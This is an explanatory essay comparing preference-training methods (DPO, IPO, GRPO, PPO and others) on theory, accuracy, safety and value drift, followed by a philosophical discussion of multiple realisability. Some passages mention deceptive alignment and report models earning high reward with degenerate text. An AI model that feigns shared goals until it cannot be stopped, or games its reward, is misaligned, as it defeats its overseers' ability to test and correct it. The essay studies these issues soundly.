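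*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves general versions of this for IPO, which also ranks responses by average win rate. For any set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank that winner first, and the proof suggests drawing good responses more often. No single distribution does this for all such preferences. For some preferences that put all the responses in a consistent order, no distribution that includes every response makes IPO reproduce the whole order.

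IPO reproduces the order under every distribution if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of the others. Bradley-Terry preferences always have this property. The example above lacks it because people prefer B to C 95% of the time but A to C only 60%. Even when the order stays the same, sampling can change IPO's probabilities. Under an additional condition on the preferences, drawing the top responses more often widens the gaps between them.

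These effects can build up when each round's policy supplies the next round's responses. Suppose A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the KL penalty is weak. If the policy mostly writes A, the next round favours C, which beats A. The following rounds favour B, then A again. A policy at the equilibrium would reproduce itself, but training may circle the equilibrium without reaching it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that such oscillations occur when updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy. With strongly transitive preferences, similar settings can instead drive the policy towards a single response. The paper finds similar behaviour for DPO and identifies gentler settings that guarantee convergence.

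DPO's average loss on a pair depends partly on how unpredictable people's choices are, which training can't change when the pairs are fixed. With online sampling, the policy generates the pairs, so it could lower the loss by writing a mixture of excellent and terrible responses, because people's choices between them are easy to predict. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of the loss for pairs drawn from the current policy, with a correction term that removes this incentive. An algorithm that treats each batch of samples as fixed data avoids the problem without the correction.

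### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose training changes the preferred response's probability from 40% to 20% and the dispreferred one's from 20% to 1%. The preferred response goes from twice as likely as the other to 20 times as likely, so the loss falls. But the total probability of all other responses rises from 40% to 79%, and the loss does not depend on which of them become more likely.

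Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. To see whether it could do damage even in the simplest case, they trained models on one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained probability included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". IPO had similar effects. In a larger experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate on a safety test from 74.4% to 33.4%.

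The cause is that responses share parameters. If each response had its own adjustable score, a small training step on one pair would always make the preferred response more likely, because its log-probability would change in proportion to 1 − π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x), which is never negative. A language model instead scores each token by taking the inner product of that token's vector and a vector h computed from the text so far.

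For example, let the token vectors be (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.2, −0.5) for "Never" and (1, 0.3) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction of the difference between their vectors, (0.2, 0.5). A step equal to this difference changes the score of "No" by −0.20, "Never" by −0.49 and "Yes" by +0.35. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most, because subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes most of what distinguishes both from "Yes".

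For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the model's hidden vectors. They sum the vectors for each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. The pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. Removing them prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

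In later experiments by Gopalan and colleagues (2025), DPOP, which penalizes displacement, outscored plain DPO. This supports the view that displacement hurts performance.

Displacement is consistent with the equivalence between RLHF and DPO. With unlimited comparisons linking all the responses, DPO's ideal optimum determines the probability of each one. With a single pair, it determines only the ratio between two probabilities, and the rest depends on the network's geometry. Online training guards against this because if "Yes" becomes more likely, the policy will start to produce it, and a good reward model will give it a low score. Offline training never samples the response, so nothing in the data corrects the error.

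### Training without a KL penalty

Developers often train models on problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some drop the KL penalty because they consider it too restrictive for long reasoning. Every policy that always answers correctly then has the maximum reward, whether it gives the same right answer every time or spreads its probability over many. Which of these policies training reaches therefore depends on the algorithm and the starting point.

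Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, find that GRPO tends to favour the right answer that was most likely at the start. A more probable answer appears more often among the samples, so it receives more of the upward pushes. Suppose that every answer has its own adjustable score, A and B are both right, and p is the total probability of a right answer. Gradient ascent on p then changes log(π(A)/π(B)) at a rate proportional to

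(1 − p) · (π(A) − π(B))

If A starts ahead of B, its lead keeps growing. The table shows a policy that starts with A twice as likely as B. Without clipping, GRPO's average update on a single problem points in the same direction, so GRPO follows the same path at a different speed.

| Policy | A | B | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Gradient ascent, once 90% of answers are right | 75% | 15% | 10% |
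| Gradient ascent, once 99% of answers are right | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Starting policy, restricted to right answers | 67% | 33% | 0% |

If A and B start out equally likely, chance variation in the samples decides which gets ahead. Lochab and colleagues confirmed both patterns in a small simulation with three right answers, where GRPO ended up concentrating on the initial favourite or, after an even start, on an arbitrary answer. Once an answer is rare, it is unlikely to recover, because GRPO can't reinforce an answer it never samples. With 16 samples per problem, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in only 1.6% of groups.

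Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *RL's Razor*. They argue that reinforcement learning selects the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. This is the policy in the table's last row, which keeps A exactly twice as likely as B.

Their theorem assumes a different procedure from ordinary gradient ascent. Each round restricts the current policy to correct answers, then finds the policy in the class that best fits the result. If every policy is available, a single round reaches the last row of the table. Gradient ascent instead takes a small step towards that fit before sampling again, so A's advantage compounds. Two algorithms can therefore optimize the same reward from the same starting model and reach different policies.

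*RL's Razor* compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using GRPO without a KL penalty, on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At similar performance on the new task, GRPO preserved the model's other abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did. These results are compatible with concentration on a favourite answer.

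A calculation shows how both findings can be true. If 30% of the starting model's answers are right, the closest always-correct policy has a KL divergence of 1.20 from it. A policy that always gives A, which had a probability of 20%, has a slightly higher divergence of 1.61. But if supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to always give a right answer that it originally gave 0.1% of the time, the divergence is 6.91. A model trained with GRPO can therefore lose most of its variety and still stay much closer to the starting model than one trained by supervised fine-tuning on someone else's answers.

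Shenfeld and colleagues also tested which feature of reinforcement learning was responsible. On the science questions, they compared four methods.

| Method | Trains on its own responses | Learns from wrong answers | Divergence from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Small |
| Reinforcing right answers only | Yes | No | Small |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Large |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | Large |

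Training on the model's own responses mattered far more than learning from wrong answers. SimPO and GRPO therefore ended in different places, even though both contrast better responses with worse ones. However, reinforcement learning was not the best possible way to preserve old abilities. In a small image-classification task, the perfectly accurate solution closest to the starting model could be calculated, and supervised fine-tuning on labels from that solution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

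*Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes the contrast another way, with supervised fine-tuning minimizing forward KL to the optimal policy and reinforcement learning minimizing reverse KL. This description assumes that there is a KL penalty, which makes the optimal policy unique, and that the supervised data is drawn from that policy. It can't explain the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, because their GRPO runs had no KL penalty.

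### What the penalty does and doesn't prevent

Even with a KL penalty, the result of training can depend on the path it takes. Dymetman repeated his three-token experiment with a policy class that could represent the target exactly. When β was small, gradient ascent from the starting model still collapsed onto very few sequences, because the strong early push towards correctness moved the policy away from the target. Starting instead from a solution found with a larger β, with the same objective and policy class, greatly reduced the collapse.

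Finite sampling is another cause. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a KL penalty favours right answers that were already likely, through two biases. First, training can reward a right answer only if it appears among the samples, and likely answers appear more often. Second, the probability a right answer gains is proportional to the probability it had before. This second bias doesn't reduce variety among right answers at the ideal optimum, because it multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. The loss of variety in the paper's model therefore comes from the right answers that sampling misses.

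Besides affecting which policy is optimal, the penalty can stabilize training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that removing the penalty made GRPO's error rise during training in small models trained from scratch with sparse reward. The penalty in those experiments kept the policy close to the version that had produced the latest samples, not to a fixed reference model, so the result doesn't show that one is necessary.

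Developers can change which policy training selects without giving up accuracy. Lochab and colleagues added a term to GRPO that rewards an even spread over right answers. On a mathematics competition, this raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points, while accuracy on single attempts remained competitive. Gai and colleagues instead gave a bonus to right answers that were unlikely under the starting model, and improved both measures. GRPO's usual concentration on a few right answers therefore comes from how it trains, and the tasks don't require it.

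The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may matter less than whether training is online. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained with GRPO, PPO and RLOO all had their useful corrections concentrated at a small fraction of token positions. All three algorithms learn from the policy's own samples, the feature that mattered most in the comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues.

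## Controlled comparisons of the methods

To find out how much the trained models differ, researchers use each method to train the same starting model on the same data. Li ran one of the largest such experiments, with about 240 training runs. Most comparisons measure accuracy or how often a judge prefers a model's answers. A few also measure safety and expressed values, and the methods can differ a great deal on those measures.

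### Twenty losses on school mathematics

Li used Qwen 2.5 Instruct models in four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with DPO and five times with each of 19 variants, using the same data and optimizer.

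With 19 comparisons against DPO, about one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance even if all the methods were equally good. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, a Bonferroni correction, which lowered it to 0.26%. No variant beat DPO by this standard, and only SimPO differed significantly from it, scoring 38.2%, which was 11.5 points lower.

This result does not prove that the other variants equal DPO. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, with an uncorrected 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. If a variant's scores vary between runs as much as DPO's, a true difference must be nearly 8 points for the corrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it with five runs per method. Li puts this threshold at one point, which is far too low. Li's estimate that the choice of loss is worth about one point is therefore more precise than the data allow.

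The five runs may not have been independent. Li found a bug that fed the model data in the same order regardless of the random seed, and repeated the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters after fixing it. But for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs had ended at exactly the same value, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in accuracy that Li reports for every method.

SimPO's low score may be partly due to its settings. Li used default values instead of tuning each variant, and gave SimPO a β of 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. Meeting that margin requires the typical token of the winning response to be about 148 times as probable as that of the losing one. Almost no pair meets it, so training pushes well-separated pairs apart nearly as hard as wrongly ranked ones, which can make a model degenerate. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because SimPO did well with the same settings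 at 7 billion parameters.

### Rankings that depend on size and scoring

The table compares five methods at two model sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter models, SimPO went from last place to first. Under strict scoring, an answer counts only if it is in the expected format, while under flexible scoring the number can appear anywhere in the response.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
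|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO leads at 7 billion parameters only under strict scoring. Under flexible scoring, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. SimPO's lead over DPO under strict scoring is also small. With 1,319 test questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone, and the 7B results amount to one run per method. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA and the smaller ones with full fine-tuning, but the two kinds of training differed little in a check at 3 billion parameters, so model size is the likelier reason for the change in ranking.

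In the 3B results, whether training appears to help depends on the scoring rule. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 10.7% to 18.0% under strict scoring but lowered it from 62.9% to 44.3% under flexible scoring. DPO also raised strict accuracy and lowered flexible accuracy, because both methods taught the model the format while making its answers worse.

The methods scored almost the same on tests other than GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best method (a version of GRPO) and the worst (SimPO) was 19.3 points on GSM8K. The gap was only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and averaged 0.47 points over three tests of general reasoning. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm is irrelevant outside the training distribution.

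A simpler explanation is that the training hardly affected general reasoning. The untrained model averaged 59.3% on the three general tests, and the trained models scored between 59.0% and 59.5%. When training doesn't change an ability, all the methods will appear equivalent on tests of it. The MATH scores don't help rank the methods either, because their range is smaller than the standard error of a single score (about 0.6 points).

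### Comparisons with tuned settings

Tuning each method removes badly chosen hyperparameters as an explanation for poor results such as SimPO's. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight offline methods, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. It gave every method the same supervised stage first. It also removed the supervised term that ORPO and a related method, ASFT, normally include in the loss, and added a β to both methods.

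The table gives each method's win rate on two tests. In the first, GPT-4o compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries of forum posts with reference summaries. In the second, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded to ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. Pairwise losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while pointwise losses also push each score up or down separately.

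| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B | ArenaHard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

The eight methods score within 5.4 points of one another on summaries, but tuning β alone raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. A comparison without this tuning could therefore have made ASFT look far worse than it is.

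On ArenaHard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. With four methods of each type, this would happen by chance one time in 70. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change their order. They expect this to matter only for tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and both types of method do poorly on very hard ones. That would explain the results on summaries, and also why Cal-DPO did no worse than DPO in Li's small models. But without an independent measure of difficulty, almost any result would fit this explanation.

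*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered more methods but tuned each one less. It compared 17 algorithms in over 3,500 runs, using 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and 27 combinations of settings per algorithm. The table shows, for seven of the methods, how often a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred the trained model to its starting point.

| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
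|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

DPO and IPO tie on summaries, but DPO leads by 18 points on dialogue. Each win rate comes from only 200 prompts, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 5 points, well below 18. The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a true win rate of 80% would appear as 62%, so the real gaps may be larger than those in the table. The study used the online version of DPO, which may account for part of its lead.

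Some models in this study earned high rewards with degenerate text. One answered a request for a summary by repeating part of a word. Spangher and colleagues therefore advise looking at win rates as well as reward.

Established methods get similar average scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports scores out of ten for eight of them, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The averages range from 8.78 for KTO to 9.05 for DPO, compared with 8.13 after supervised fine-tuning alone. The gap was larger for one model, Mistral 7B, where KTO scored 7.9 and ORPO 9.1.

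### Do the algebraic classes predict the scores?

If Gaikwad's program Opal sorted the losses correctly and training reached their optima, methods in the same class should score alike. The next table lists some of Opal's classes with the accuracies Li measured at 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over five runs.

| Opal's verdict | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Same form as DPO | SPPO 52.6%, cDPO 50.7%, DPO 49.8%, APO 48.1% |
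| One form shared by SimPO and ORPO | ORPO 53.9%, SimPO 38.2% |
| Other forms | IPO 52.4%, SLiC's hinge loss 49.9% |
| Irreducible | KTO 50.5% |

A method's class does not predict its score. SimPO and ORPO are in the same class, but their scores differ by almost 16 points, the widest gap between any two of the 20 methods. Neither KTO nor the hinge loss is in DPO's class, yet both score within a point of DPO.

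A correct formal analysis separates SimPO from ORPO, so the gap between them is not evidence against formal analysis in general. In Li's experiment, ORPO's supervised term may explain most of its score, since supervised fine-tuning alone reached 54.4%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues removed that term and tuned both methods, SimPO and ORPO finished 1.4 points apart on summaries and 0.6 points apart on ArenaHard. These small gaps don't confirm Opal's class, because DPO and IPO scored about as close to both methods.

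Similar scores are equally poor evidence that two losses are the same. In Li's runs, SPPO's loss diverged to 84 and Cal-DPO's ended between 10 and 45, so judged by their losses, both had failed to train properly. Both still scored slightly higher than DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K evidently depends on something these losses share with DPO, perhaps just exposure to correct answers in the right format, and not on how well training minimized each loss.

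The distinction between pairwise and pointwise losses has been more useful than Opal's classes. It is visible in the equation, and scores divided along this line in two model families. But both groups are broad, and methods in the same group can have different optima, as DPO and IPO do.

### Safety on unfamiliar requests

Equally accurate models can still respond differently to harmful requests. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model separately with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, each time starting from the same fine-tuned model and using the same mixture of general and safety data. They measured how often each resulting model complied with harmful requests, using a larger model as judge. The judge's safety ratings matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time.

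The first column of results covers requests from the same collection as the training data, and the other two cover collections not used in training.

| Method | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

On familiar requests, the four methods are within 7 points of one another, and a developer who tested only those might call the methods interchangeable. On the unfamiliar requests in DataAdvisor, ORPO complies with nearly half of the harmful requests and PPO with one in fifty. In Li's experiment, by contrast, differences shrank on unfamiliar tests. Li's training had left general reasoning unchanged, whereas safety training greatly changed the response to unfamiliar requests, and the methods differed in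 how far that change carried over.

The experiment does not show that the losses caused these differences, because Janiak and colleagues tuned only PPO's KL penalty and gave KTO a β of 0.5 and DPO a β of 0.1. The larger β probably kept KTO closer to the starting model, which complied with most of the unfamiliar requests. Another result suggests that distance from the starting model matters. The team had the starting model write 16 answers to each request and used PPO's reward model to pick the best one. The chosen answers still complied with 73.9% of the DataAdvisor requests, because the team could choose only among the starting model's own answers.

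Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, also tested unfamiliar material. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. The tests moved from forum posts to news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. The methods generalized differently, but the data used to adapt a model to the new material often mattered more. The best Llama model on news summaries, which beat the human reference 83.4% of the time, was trained to imitate a larger model's summaries, without a preference loss. Training on such synthetic data also made the models' responses much less varied.

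The training data can matter as much as the loss. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept the loss fixed and varied only the training pairs. Higher-quality preferred responses consistently improved the model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

### Values, personality and honesty

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless material such as GSM8K and compared the side effects of six training objectives, including supervised fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO and fine-tuning with a KL penalty. After training on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the models were about equally easy to trick into answering harmful requests. The differences grew with more training on GSM8K. At 800,000 tokens, 8.7% of the attacks succeeded against the ORPO model, the lowest rate of the six.

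The evidence on attacks is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On the other three training sets, the average attack success rates for the six objectives are within 1.6 points of one another, with margins of error of nearly 2 points. The summary says the KL penalty improves robustness, but on GSM8K it had the highest average attack success rate, at 11.5% compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning.

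Personality tests separated the methods more clearly. The team asked the models whether they agreed with statements designed to reveal narcissism, psychopathy and a manipulative outlook. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO agreed noticeably more often than the original model. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no significant change. Scores on the standard tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed largely stable under most of the objectives, so those tests alone would have missed the difference in personality.

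Two features of the design make the cause uncertain. First, DPO and ORPO trained on unsafe rejected answers that supervised fine-tuning did not use. Second, the DPO loss printed in the paper has no reference policy, and the ORPO loss uses the same margin as DPO instead of odds. If the code matches the equations, the DPO and ORPO runs differed mainly in ORPO's supervised term, and the study provides little evidence about either method in its usual form.

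Methods can also shift a model's stances in different directions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on the same preference data, UltraFeedback. Before and after training, they asked each model open-ended questions about contested topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers. The table shows the change in the average probability of each stance on immigration, in percentage points.

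| Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |

All three methods made the model less neutral, but PPO and SimPO moved it towards support and DPO moved it mostly towards opposition. Bhatia and colleagues regard these shifts as small and find that supervised fine-tuning has the most influence on a model's values. The preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback express nearly the same values, so the methods had little to learn from, and the direction of each shift may be a side effect or due to chance. The team therefore built a synthetic dataset in which the two responses clearly differ in values, and the three methods still produced different outcomes from the same pairs.

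The largest model in any of these comparisons has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026 have, and Li's results show that a ranking of methods can change between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The comparisons also measure only the models' outputs, so they do not show whether methods that produce similar answers make similar changes inside the network.

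## What the equivalences imply for multiple realisability

Two networks that give similar answers may or may not work in the same way. Philosophers have debated a similar question about minds, called multiple realisability, since the 1960s. The equivalence results may weaken the evidence from the training methods' shared success. How much they weaken it depends on what counts as a separate realisation and on whether the methods could have failed separately.

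### Hunger, money and corkscrews

In the 1950s, some philosophers proposed that sensations such as pain are brain states. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, set out an objection he first published in 1967. The theory requires all creatures in pain, from mammals to octopuses, to share a single physical and chemical state. It would fail if even one psychological state, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in mammals and octopuses. Putnam suggested that pain is instead a functional state, defined by how it links sensations, behaviour and other states rather than by what the organism is made of. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as a likely example of multiple realisation, because humans rely on the hippocampus for it and bees rely on very different structures called mushroom bodies.

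In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument beyond psychology. If an economic law about monetary exchange is true, it holds whether people pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signed cheques. These exchanges have nothing interesting in common as physical events.

Not every physical difference makes a new realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts Lawrence Shapiro's example of two corkscrews, one of steel and one of aluminium. The metals don't differ in any property that matters for removing corks, so the two corkscrews are one realisation. Polger and Shapiro turn this idea into a test in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*. In the usual case, one science classifies things by what they do and another by how they do it. A and B are multiple realisations of a kind if they meet four conditions.

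1. A and B have the same function.
2. A and B have different kinds of mechanism.
3. The features that separate their mechanisms are among those that give them the same function.
4. The difference in mechanism is distinct from the ordinary variation among things with that function.

Two crows' wings with different numbers of feathers fail the test for multiple realisation. Other cases are harder to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Polger and Shapiro, who devised the test, denied in 2012 that camera eyes and compound eyes are multiple realisations, then accepted the example in their 2016 book. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the test may also exclude cases that biologists care about, in which an organism keeps a function although its parts have changed.

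### The argument in premises

The case for discounting the methods' shared success has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Several preference-training methods produce aligned behaviour.
2. These methods are equivalent.
3. Equivalent methods are one realiser.
4. Therefore, their success shows only one realisation of aligned behaviour.

The conclusion follows only if "equivalent" keeps the same meaning throughout and "aligned behaviour" means the same thing for every method, and neither condition is easy to meet.

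### Is the behaviour aligned?

Most of the controlled comparisons used accuracy tests and preference judgements, and a model can do well on both and still deceive its users. Refusing harmful requests is closer to what people mean by alignment, but how much the methods differ there depends on the test. In the experiment by Janiak and colleagues, all four methods made the model safer on familiar kinds of request, but ORPO worked much less well than PPO on unfamiliar ones.

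According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made the related complaint that philosophers of mind tended to describe psychological states coarsely and brains finely, so one state seemed to have many physical bases. Anyone who counts "refuses harmful requests" as one behaviour, and every change to a loss function as a new method, will find multiple realisation in the same way. On a finer description, the ORPO and PPO models behave differently, so they no longer count as two realisations of the same function.

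An experiment on ferrets raises the same difficulty. Researchers redirected the animals' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. Polger and Shapiro deny that this is multiple realisation, because the rewired ferrets saw significantly worse than normal ones.

Matching behaviour would not settle the matter either. Putnam called similar behaviour a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. Polger and Shapiro add that two systems can behave identically in the same circumstances and still differ in psychological function. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share people's goals until they can no longer stop it. Such a model could pass every test that an honest model passes.

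The premise is therefore well supported only for the modest property of complying with fewer harmful requests of roughly the kind used in training, and is much less secure for alignment in general.

### Equivalent in which sense?

In some senses, the second premise is true of some groups of methods, such as RLHF and DPO under ideal conditions. But it is false of preference optimization as a whole, since even DPO and IPO generally have different optima.

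Even a careful definition of sameness may not give a single correct count of methods. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual modern version divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions here. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, although the subtraction version is slower and the other requires division.

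The language used to describe two algorithms can settle in advance whether they count as the same. On a very simple computer that divides by repeated subtraction, the two versions may become the same program. Blass and colleagues therefore insist on a language that can express each algorithm at its natural level of detail. Preference losses face the same problem, since Gaikwad described SPPO in a way that removed its difference from DPO before comparing the two.

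Counting methods as the same when they are nearly the same leads to a different problem, because small differences add up. Suppose a developer mixes the DPO and IPO losses, both at β = 1 in the notation of the GPO family, and shifts the weight from DPO to IPO in 100 small steps. For a pair in which 90% of people prefer the first response, the best margin falls from 2.20 to 0.80, by an average of 0.014 per step. No realistic experiment could distinguish one step from the next, and no particular step turns one method into the other. But if the reference policy makes the two responses equally likely, the preferred response's share falls from 90% under DPO to 69% under IPO.

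Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two programs are the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. A mathematician who uses the underlying idea in a proof may treat them as the same, while an engineer with little memory to spare may treat them as different. DPO and PPO clearly differ for a developer planning how much computing power to use. Someone weighing evidence about alignment needs to know whether one method could have failed where the other succeeded. A shared ideal optimum makes such a difference in outcome less likely but does not rule it out, because real training does not stop at that optimum.

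### Two ways to sort a list

Even perfect equivalence would not establish the third premise. Mergesort divides a list into halves, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one item, moves smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and repeats this on each side. Both turn any list of distinct numbers into the same sorted list, so they match more closely than RLHF and DPO, whose agreement depends on ideal conditions. Yet *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats mergesort and quicksort as two algorithms, as most programmers would. LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts* notes that a device's outputs alone do not show which algorithm it uses. If mergesort and quicksort are two realisations of sorting, then methods can produce equivalent results and still be different realisers.

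However, the distinct algorithms in this example are hard to count. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inspection and merging the stacks. With 40 papers, there are eight stacks of five. Stacks of one paper would make the procedure mergesort, while a single stack of 40 would make it insertion sort, which places each item directly into its position. Small changes in stack size lead from one to the other. A similar series leads from quicksort to insertion sort, so a chain of minor variations connects all three.

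Cognitive scientists deal with this by specifying a level of description. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that several algorithms can carry out one function, such as choosing the option with the highest expected value. A system might calculate every value, use a rule of thumb or average a few imagined outcomes. Each algorithm can run on neurons or silicon. Preference training also has several levels, and the equivalence results do not apply equally to all of them.

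| What counts as the realiser | When two methods are one realiser | What the equivalence results establish |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Their losses or ideal optima match | RLHF and DPO share an ideal optimum under certain conditions |
| The training algorithm | They make the same updates | GRPO and RLOO do so for right-or-wrong rewards and groups of two, apart from clipping and the KL penalty |
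| The trained network | Their networks use the same mechanism | Nothing directly, because the theorems concern updates and response probabilities |

The trained network is the best candidate for what realises aligned behaviour, because it produces the aligned answer. A sorting algorithm runs whenever someone sorts a list, but a training method has normally finished before anyone uses the model, so it is part of the network's history. Two factories that make identical steel corkscrews do not create two realisations of a corkscrew, and one factory can make corkscrews of two designs. Similarly, DPO and PPO might produce the same mechanism, while two runs of DPO might produce different ones.

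The eye offers a comparison from biology. Putnam observed that the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells into virtually identical structures. On that description, two evolutionary histories led to one realiser. But Mark Couch, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, points out that octopus and primate eyes differ in their pigments, their retinas and how they focus light. He concludes that they also differ in function, since they respond to different light and at different speeds.

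Two networks can have different weights but the same mechanism. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes a network's list of weights but not its output. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the differences between them are as irrelevant to the mechanism as a corkscrew's colour is to how it works. A more relevant difference would be between a network that detects what makes a request dangerous and one that detects only wording it was trained to refuse. But those two would probably respond differently to an unfamiliar request, so they would not have quite the same function.

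Shapiro poses a dilemma for multiple realisability. If two mechanisms do not differ in ways that matter to the function, they are one realisation, but if they do, the functions usually differ too. Kenneth Aizawa replies that a change in one part can offset a change in another, so that the result stays exactly the same. Trained networks might contain such cases, but finding them would require examining the networks themselves.

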